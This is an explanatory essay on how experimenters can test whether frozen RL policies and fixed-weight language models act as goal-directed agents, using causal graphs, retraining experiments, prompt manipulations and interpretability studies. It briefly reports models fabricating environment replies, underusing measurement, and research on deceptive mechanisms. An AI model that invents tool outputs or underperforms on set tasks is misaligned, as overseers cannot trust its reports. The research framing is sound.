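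Mechanised graphs keep the loop. Suppose two drivers on a narrow road each want to keep to the same side as the other. Each driver's best rule is to copy the other's, so arrows run both ways between their decision rules. The equations have two solutions, both drivers on the left or both on the right, and the graph does not determine which occurs. Other games may have no solution. If one player wants to match the other's choice, the other wants to differ, and neither can randomise, no pair of rules satisfies both. Kenton and colleagues accept this because the solutions correspond to the game's equilibria, and a game may have none, one or several. They also report White and Chalak's (2009) objection that the effect of an intervention is ill-defined when the equations lack a unique solution. The leave-one-out procedure avoids this problem for the drivers, because fixing one driver's rule determines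 the other's. The experimenter can therefore find both arrows without knowing which side the drivers would settle on by themselves.

In a factored set, the factors must determine every variable, including which side each driver uses. The modeller could add a factor for the local convention, left or right, and make both drivers' rules functions of it. This would determine the side, but the model would no longer represent that each driver would switch if the other did. To represent that, the modeller would need to add an override factor for each driver, as for the mouse, and specify what each driver does when the other's override is in force.

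## A reinforcement-learning policy during and after training

The mouse on the ice kept learning from round to round, and every experiment relied on that. Engineers, however, train most reinforcement-learning policies by trial and error and then freeze them before anyone uses them, so a policy always responds to the same observation in the same way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the frozen policy, in general, is not.

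### A thermostat and its designer

Their simpler case is a thermostat that turns on a heater when the room is cold. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on in a cold room, and the room gets colder. Designers who had known about the change would probably have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

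The thermostat's output does change, since the altered heater now runs all the time. A modeller who recorded only how long the heater runs, and not the temperature the thermostat senses, might mistake this for adaptation. An experimenter can detect the mistake with the second cutting test. With the heater disconnected, the thermostat keeps calling for heat if she holds the room at 15°C and stops if she holds it at 25°C. It responds to the temperature even when its output has no effect, so the response does not count as purposeful.

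A frozen policy usually behaves like the habitual mouse. If engineers freeze the mouse's policy and then move the cheese to the left, the policy keeps choosing right until they train it again. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to include the process that creates an agent may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

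A frozen policy can pursue its goal as competently as one that is still learning, as long as the world stays as it was in training, so this result does not mean that frozen policies are harmless.

### A frozen program that adapts

Some frozen policies do adapt. An example is a mouse that runs a fixed program we devised. In nine rounds out of ten, on average, it repeats its last choice if that choice led to cheese and switches sides if it did not. In the other rounds, it picks a side at random.

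On the original ice, the mouse gets cheese with probability 0.70 when it goes right and 0.30 when it goes left. It switches direction with probability 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 after going right, and 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 after going left. In the long run it goes right 68 per cent of the time. If the experimenter permanently moves the cheese to the left, the mouse ends up going left 68 per cent of the time.

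This response also passes the second cutting test. When a machine throws the mouse left or right regardless of its choice, both choices lead to cheese equally often, so the mouse chooses right half the time wherever the cheese is. The mouse stops responding to the ice when the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of the mouse's position. The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility, even though the program is frozen and gets cheese in only 57 per cent of rounds, when 70 per cent is possible.

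A trained policy could contain a program of this kind. If engineers train it in many versions of the world and let it remember recent rounds, it does better by inferring which version it is in, and it can keep doing so after they freeze its weights.

Whether such a policy counts as an agent depends on what the experimenter treats as one round. If a round is a single trip across the ice, the mouse's settled behaviour changes when the cheese moves, so the policy counts as an agent. If a round is a whole life of a thousand trips, the policy does not count, because the remembered outcomes are observations within the round and the rule that maps them to choices never changes. Treating each trip as a round seems more informative for a policy that people will use for a long time in changing conditions, because it shows whether the policy will adapt.

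### Retraining as an experiment

To test the training process, an experimenter can turn Algorithm 1 into a laboratory procedure:

1. Choose a function for each mechanism of the simulated environment.
2. Train a new policy in that environment until its behaviour settles, and record what it does.
3. Repeat this for other functions, and compare policies whose environments differ in one mechanism only.

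The mouse's position can depend on its choice in four deterministic ways, and its reward can depend on its position in four. This makes 16 environments, and each needs its own training run. The table shows the best choice in each.

| Where the mouse lands | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | Always cheese | Never cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where it chose | right | left | tie | tie |
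| on the opposite side | left | right | tie | tie |
| always on the left | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| always on the right | tie | tie | tie | tie |

Comparing policies along a row tests the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule, and comparing them down a column tests the arrow from the ice. The same 16 runs also include the cuts, since the choice does not affect the position in the last two rows and the position does not affect the reward in the last two columns.

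Three runs are enough to find both arrows: the top-left run, its neighbour to the right and its neighbour below. Showing that responses disappear after the cuts takes all twelve runs that end in a tie, because the policies must not vary along either of the last two rows or down either of the last two columns.

Each further two-valued variable in the chain multiplies the number of runs by four, so three variables after the choice need 64 runs and ten need more than a million. A two-valued variable has 16 possible functions if it has two two-valued parents, and 256 if it has three. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the next state can depend on the current state and action in 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, deterministic ways.

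An experimenter could therefore test only a small selection of these functions. Any arrow she found would still be real, but if she found no arrow, she could conclude only that the changes she tried had no effect. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient discovery methods could replace the leave-one-out procedure, though they usually require extra assumptions.

Testing systems with several trained parts takes more care. To test the actor in the actor-critic system, the experimenter has to freeze the critic at a chosen rule while the actor trains, then repeat this with other critic rules.

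### Ties, seeds and imperfect training

Training starts from a random seed, which determines things like the policy's initial behaviour and the actions it tries. A good learner finds a clearly better choice from almost any seed, but when the best choices are tied, the seed may determine which one it learns.

Suppose the policy settles on left or right with equal probability in each tied environment. With one run per environment, the cheese arrow passes the second cutting test only if the four policies in each of the last two rows agree. The chance of this is 1/8 for each row, so 1/64 for both. In the other 98 per cent of cases, the experimenter would conclude that the cheese is not the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents break ties in a fixed order (Assumption 3), but ordinary training does not guarantee such an order.

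She can reduce the problem by training with many seeds and comparing how often each policy results. A change from "right with every seed" to "left with every seed" is then easy to distinguish from a tie, where the seeds split about evenly. With 20 seeds per environment, she needs 320 runs.

More seeds do not help if the learner treats some ties differently from others. A simple learner that strengthens whatever it did just before a reward will settle on an early choice if it always gets cheese. If it never gets cheese, it keeps choosing at random, because no choice is strengthened. The trained policies then differ between the two environments, even though both choices are equally good in each. The experimenter could break every tie the same way by adding a tiny bonus for going right, but the learner would then have to detect the bonus.

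Small differences are also a problem for Assumption 2, that agents choose optimally. When the mouse lands where it chose with probability 0.75, the number of trials it needs depends on how far the cheese odds are from one half.

| Chance of cheese on the right | Chance of success after choosing right | After choosing left | Trials of each choice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | about 11 |
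| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | about 200 |
| 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.495 | about 20,000 |

The last column gives the number of trials at which the difference in success reaches twice its standard error. If training stops after 1,000 rounds, the policy will almost certainly respond when the odds change from 0.9 to 0.1, but it may well ignore a change from 0.51 to 0.49. The experimenter should therefore make large changes.

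Assumption 2 also requires the policy to make the best choice in every situation, including those it rarely encounters once trained. A robot that always takes the short corridor gets little training in what to do in the long one, so its behaviour there may depend on its random seed. An experimenter who compares behaviour in the long corridor may then find a response that is only an effect of the seed.

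Assumption 5, on imposing arbitrary functions, causes no such trouble in a simulator.

Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithms by reasoning through small examples, not by training systems and comparing the results. In December 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* described their algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. The three studies below do not run it either, but each addresses a related question.

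### A policy that is told about the change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider policies that receive a description of how the world has changed and must respond well at once, without retraining, as a doctor must after moving to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment. Richens and Everitt prove that if a policy does this for a large enough set of changes, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct a causal model of the world from the policy's choices.

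The proof relies on finding the point at which the policy's decision changes. Suppose a painkiller is worth +1 to a patient who has a certain disease and −1 to one who does not. An observer wants to know the probability P that a patient in a new ward has the disease. She tells the doctor that the next patient comes from this ward with probability m and otherwise certainly has the disease. The expected value of the painkiller is then m(2P − 1) + (1 − m). If the doctor stops prescribing it when m rises above 0.8, the expected value must be zero at m = 0.8, so 2P − 1 = −0.25 and P = 0.375.

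The observer can repeat this in a ward where every patient has a second disease and in one where nobody does. If P differs between the two wards, the second disease affects the first. The observer can thus infer a causal relation between the diseases from the doctor's choices, without measuring either disease.

The reconstruction is exact if the policy is optimal, except in a negligible set of finely balanced worlds. If the policy is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the estimated probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with two hidden binary variables. When the policy could lose up to 30 per cent of the difference in value between its two options, they recovered the direction of causation in about 90 per cent of the worlds, where guessing would get half right. They constructed these policies,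 rather than training them, by computing the best decision and choosing at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted loss.

The theorem assumes adaptation instead of testing for it, but it shows that a fully adaptable frozen policy's responses must carry the same information as an approximate causal model of the world. The observer's questions could also be used to test for adaptation, because a policy whose decision never changes as m goes from 0 to 1 shows no evidence of adapting.

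The result applies only to decisions, such as a diagnosis, that do not affect the part of the world that the utility depends on. It therefore does not cover the mouse, whose choice affects where it lands. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which would cover cases like the mouse's.

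### New goals in the same world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world fixed and change the goal. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another. If it achieves many such goals nearly as often as the best possible policy, an observer can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each state.

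The observer gives the agent either-or goals and sees which alternative it pursues. For example, a mouse on ice might have to choose between landing where it intended at most k times in 100 attempts and doing so more than k times, and its first move must show which task it has chosen. If it lands where it intended with probability 0.75, a competent mouse prefers the second task when k is small and the first when k is large. It switches at about k = 75, and the observer can infer the probability from that switch.

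Let P be the true probability, n the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and δ the agent's greatest failure rate relative to the best policy. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.06. It rises only to about 0.09 if the agent succeeds half as often as the best policy. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the observer can learn nothing about them from such an agent.

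They also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They increased the amount of experience in steps and retrained the agents ten times on different experience of the same length. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater length n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem's assumptions about the agents therefore seem stronger than the method needs, at least in a world this small. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions.

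A policy of this kind need not adapt in the sense of Kenton and colleagues. Suppose a mouse with a frozen policy goes to whichever side an instruction names. If we treat the instruction as an observation, the mouse's rule never changes. If we treat the instruction as part of the reward mechanism, the mouse responds to that mechanism but fails the second cutting test, because it still follows the instruction when the throwing machine makes its choice useless. The thermostat likewise still calls for heat when no heater is connected.

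According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to a changed world requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose two features of the world always change together. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

### Scoring a policy by its behaviour

The predictive score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can assess a frozen policy because it requires no retraining. In the paper's mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on a desire for cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69.

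The score does not test for adaptation. On our icy floor, a mouse that always turns right from habit scores 0.69 for pursuing cheese, the same as one that has worked out the best choice. If we move the cheese to the left, the habitual mouse makes the worse choice every time and still scores 0.69, because reliably doing badly counts as equally strong evidence of a goal. The paper mentions a signed version, which would give the habitual mouse −0.69 after the move, so computing the signed score in both worlds would distinguish the two mice. The paper leaves scoring under interventions to future work and suggests it might separate true goals from spurious ones.

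Its experiments use a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal worth 10 points and a cliff worth −10. The policies mix optimal moves with random ones. One score uses the grid's actual reward, and the other uses the best-fitting reward a neural network could find.

| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
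| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as behaviour becomes more random, as they should. Another experiment widened the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policies. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed at about 34, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicted well. With one goal square, the search for the best-fitting reward reached only 34.3, below the actual reward's 37.8, so it probably missed the best explanation. According to the paper, the search gives only a lower bound.

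*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this score on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also questions attempts to find goals in a system's internal states, because researchers have to look for objectives that nobody has specified. Retraining experiments partly avoid this objection, because whether training produces a different policy after the cheese moves is a fact about the training process and doesn't depend on the goal an observer has in mind. However, saying what the goal is still depends on the observer's choice of variables.

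### Training and use as separate factors

A factored set can express the conclusion about frozen policies in terms of histories. Suppose the experimenter randomly draws the position and reward functions for training, then draws another pair for the world in which she uses the frozen policy. These four functions and the seed are five factors. The history of the trained policy contains the seed and the two training functions, but neither of the later functions. The policy is therefore entangled with the training functions and orthogonal to the later ones. By contrast, how often the mouse with the fixed program goes right depends on the later functions.

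The separate draws are essential because if people always use a policy in the world where they trained it, the two pairs of functions are identical, and no one can tell from data which pair the policy depends on. The merged graph for the bandit has the same limitation.

Making the seed a factor also clarifies the problem of ties. When the choice has no effect on position and the seed alone breaks ties, the policy's history contains only the seed. The policy is then orthogonal to the reward function, even though individual runs differ, so the analysis need not assume a fixed order. Algorithm 1 can get the same result by comparing probabilities across seeds.

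The two methods can disagree if the learner breaks ties in a way that depends on both the seed and the reward. Suppose half the seeds lead to "right" when cheese always comes and "left" when it never does, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then results half the time in both worlds, so comparing frequencies shows no response. But the policy's history contains the reward function, and running the same seed in both worlds would reveal the dependence. The same coincidence occurred in the earlier example with fair coins, where the dependence also served no purpose.

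Histories show only what a policy depends on, so a researcher who uses factored sets this way still needs a separate test for purpose, such as the cuts in the last two rows and columns of the mouse's table.

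## A language model with fixed weights

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers usually leave them fixed once people start using it. A model with fixed weights should generally not count as an agent, by the argument about frozen policies. But people can tell a language model about its situation in words. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans usually adapt when they learn that the consequences of their actions have changed, and they point out that such a change is easy to describe to humans in natural language.

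### The prompt as a mechanism

Suppose a language model operates a green button and a red button in a greenhouse to keep the plants healthy. Its prompt, the text it reads before it answers, contains a manual explaining what each button does, followed by today's soil reading. Whether the model is an agent depends on which parts of the prompt we treat as observations.

If the whole prompt is an observation, the decision rule is the function from prompts to answers. The weights fix this function, so the experimenter cannot change it by changing the prompt. No arrow runs into the decision rule, so the model is not an agent.

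If we treat only the soil reading as an observation, the manual describes the mechanism by which the buttons affect the plants. The decision rule is how the model responds to each soil reading, given the manual. Rewriting the manual for every round is a mechanism intervention, and the model reads about it before choosing. If the model then presses the other button, its decision rule has changed even though its weights are the same.

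Strictly, the experimenter should change both the pipes and the manual. If she changed only the pipes, the model would not learn of the change, like the firm that never hears about its customers. Changing only the manual would show her how the model responds to what it has read, whether or not the manual is accurate.

The result again depends on what the modeller labels a mechanism, and a critic could object to that. But if the modeller treated everything as an observation, people wouldn't count as agents either, because the function from everything a person has ever seen and heard to what she does next need not change when she learns something new. Anyone who counts the firm as an agent has to treat some of its information as information about a mechanism, and the manual is information of that kind.

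### A two-button test

A model that presses the correct button may be adapting to what it believes the buttons do, following an instruction that names a button, or repeating a pattern from training, where green usually goes with "go" and red with "stop". To separate these explanations, the experimenter keeps the soil dry and independently varies the manual and a line such as "Press green". The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that a model that adapts breaks ties in favour of green.

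| Manual | Button named in the line | Adapts to believed effects | Follows the line | Repeats the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only green waters the plants | green | green | green | green |
| only red waters them | red | red | red | green |
| only red waters them | green | red | green | green |
| both buttons water them | red | green | red | green |
| neither button waters them | green | green | green | green |
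| only green waters them, in new words | green | green | green | may change |

The second row reverses the outcomes. This rules out the pattern from training but not the instruction, because the experimenter has changed the line to match the manual. In the third row, the line and the manual conflict. If the model presses green there, it is following the line even though the manual implies that this will leave the plants dry.

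In the fourth and fifth rows, the choice no longer affects the outcome, as in Kenton and colleagues' second cutting test. A model that adapts has no reason to respond to the manual here, so it should press the same button in both cases if the line is held fixed. It might reasonably use the line to break the tie between the buttons, so switching buttons when only the line changes is weaker evidence against adaptation than pressing green in the third row.

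The last row changes only the manual's wording. Suppose the model presses green in 90 of 100 runs with the original manual and in 20 of 100 with the reversed one. If it presses green in only 30 of 100 runs with a reworded version of the original, most of the apparent adaptation could be a reaction to phrasing.

These experiments cost far less than retraining. Where the mouse needed 320 training runs, a language model would need only 320 short answers.

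Psychologists use a related test called outcome devaluation. They train a person or animal to earn an outcome, then make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to do this with a language-model agent. The experimenter either stops rewarding the outcome without saying so or tells the agent that the outcome has lost its value. In the greenhouse, the experimenter could tell the model that the plants are plastic. This resembles the first cutting test, because the buttons still control the water but the water no longer affects the plants.

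### Patterns and instructions in tested models

Patterns from training can override a stated rule. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, players rearrange words to change the rules, so lava may become safe. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, compared the probability a model gave to the move that fits the current rule with the probability it gave to the move that fits the word's usual meaning. Llama-3-70B favoured the usual meaning by 0.18 when they stated the rules in English, but favoured the current rule by 0.29 when they wrote the rules as program code. The last row of our table is meant to detect this kind of reversal, where changing only the notation changes the model's preference. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier and predicted the next word without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for current models.

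Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid. It collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, and in 17 per cent of runs when they removed the door, which made the key useless. Without the door, 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves still went towards the key. This experiment comes close to the first cutting test. The model collected the key much less often once it had no use, so the key was mainly a means to an end. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model still went towards the useless key because keys are associated with progress in games.

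In another grid with two equally short routes, the model took the route with a useless key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

Following an instruction can look like sensitivity to the situation. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models prompts with a field that determined which of six actions was right. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max chose correctly every time, even when Jia deleted everything except this field. But in that test the field contained the code for the action itself, so a model only had to copy it. When Jia substituted the field from an unrelated event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it in 96 per cent of cases. Jia does not claim that the models are agents. The experiment also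 doesn't test the case in the third row of our table, where the text names one action and the described effects favour the other.

The clearest evidence for adaptation comes from a task in which models learn of a reversal only by making a mistake. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) showed people and models four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, either "left" or "right" earned money. Later, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning. A player who learns each word separately has to make four mistakes, while a player who infers from the first mistake that all four answers have reversed makes only that one.

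In the sessions that showed this kind of inference, accuracy fell to almost zero at the reversal, then rose on the next trial to about 80 per cent for models and over 90 per cent for people. These figures are partly a result of selection, since Zeng and Wang classified sessions by accuracy on that same trial. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were less common for models than for people, and more common for larger open-weight models than for smaller ones. The proprietary models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better than the open-weight ones.

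If one trial counts as a round, these models changed their decision rules while their weights stayed fixed. The experiment did not include a cut, so it doesn't show that the models switched rules to get the money.

### Whose goal is it?

The greenhouse model gets its goal from the prompt. This doesn't matter under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency more strictly, as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. It argues that when the prompt supplies the objective, we can explain the behaviour without assuming that the model has one of its own. None of the paper's experiments on deception established that a model had its own objective, and its authors know of no other experiment that has.

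In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered seven models things they seemed to prefer without being told to. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted 94 per cent of further choices, so the preferences were consistent.

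They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
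|---|---|
| high-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| instruction to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better and that the judges could tell. In this experiment, then, the quality of the writing depended on the instructions but not on what the writing would achieve, which suggests that the models did not choose it for the sake of the outcome.

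The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case they never learnt of the change. The fourth result is some evidence against this, because describing a harmful outcome did affect the quality of their work. But training may have taught the models to do worse work whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not they believe it. The same models could also still adapt their choices, rather than their effort, in a task like the greenhouse.

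### Effort towards a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied effort directly. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

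In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model builds the tallest two-block tower it can. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and measurements have a random error of about 10 per cent. The model can repeat measurements any number of times. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then used this accuracy to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

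With three blocks, a random pair has an expected height of 15 cm and the tallest pair 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill should let it reach 16.2 cm, but its towers average 15.9 cm. It scores (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are, on average, as tall as its skill allows.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building such towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall short whenever they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro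 measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking any.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed. But a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and such a goal would compete with careful measurement. The score also doesn't measure adaptation, because the experimenters never changed the effects of the model's actions.

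All eight models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the method would still apply to them. Several of the 2026 studies include more recent models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, but these are not the strongest models available in late 2026.

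### Neurons and concepts

A model could solve a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone doesn't show which one it uses. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by examining activations, the numbers each layer of a network computes from the layer before. A concept such as "which button waters the plants" would be a function of many activations, much as temperature is a function of many particles' energies. Factored spaces should therefore suit this problem.

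Suppose t is 0 if the manual says that the green button waters the plants and 1 if it says that the red button does. Suppose also that w is 0 or 1 depending on which of two wordings the manual uses. The experimenter draws t and w independently, so they are the factors. One neuron, n₁, stores the parity of t and w, and another, n₂, stores w. Neither neuron alone records which button works, but the parity of n₁ and n₂ does, because the two copies of w cancel.

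| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| neuron n₁ | {t, w} |
| neuron n₂ | {w} |
| parity of n₁ and n₂ | {t} |

In the factored set, the parity is a variable like any other. The parity is strictly before n₁ in structural time, although the network computes n₁ first, so "before" again means "more basic". The factors are also easier to choose than they were for the thermometer, because the experimenter writes the prompts and can vary their parts independently.

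Histories can also express the three explanations of the two-button test. If the model adapts, its answer has history {t}. If it follows the line, its answer has history {l}, where l is the button that the line names. If it always presses green, its answer has an empty history, or {w} if the habit depends on the wording.

Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to the interpretability of neural networks but do not develop this. No one seems to have published an application of factored sets to the inside of a trained network. The nearest result is from *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which reports that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend to split their activations into parts that correspond to parts of the world. They do this early in training, even when it makes their predictions less accurate. If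 larger models do the same, researchers might be able to identify candidate factors from the network's activations. The paper describes this as plausible, but its experiments used small networks.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes, and cites an application to the language model Alpaca. The basic experiment copies activations from one run into another. In the toy network, both neurons are 0 in a run with t = 0 and w = 0. If we copy in n₂ = 1 from a run with the other wording, the parity becomes 1. If the network uses the parity to choose, it will then press red, although the manual specifies green.

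The factored set as it stands cannot represent this experiment, because its chimera function changes only t and w, and no prompt with w = 0 makes n₂ equal to 1. The modeller would have to add an override factor for each neuron she wanted to change, as with the mouse's decision rule.

This limitation matters in practice because a network may contain information that it does not use. Arghal and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and it identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal in the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. But when the researchers copied in activations from a grid with the player or the goal in a different place, the model's choices changed only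 if they copied them into all layers at once.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in the same model. They could predict from its activations how decided it was about its next move. Yet pushing the activations in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for up to 12 words or word fragments worked in 21 per cent of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work better.

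Editing the model's written reasoning worked much better. Given one grid with reasoning from a different one, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown. An experimenter who rewrites the greenhouse manual therefore needs to let the model reason again from scratch. If she keeps the old reasoning, the model may press the old button, and she could wrongly conclude that it was acting out of habit rather than as an agent.

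Both frameworks also leave open which functions of the activations to accept as concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) is about whether causal abstraction is enough for mechanistic interpretability. One reason to doubt this is that if a layer's activations differ for every prompt, then anything the prompt determines is some function of them, including which button waters the plants. This would be true even of an untrained network that presses buttons at random.
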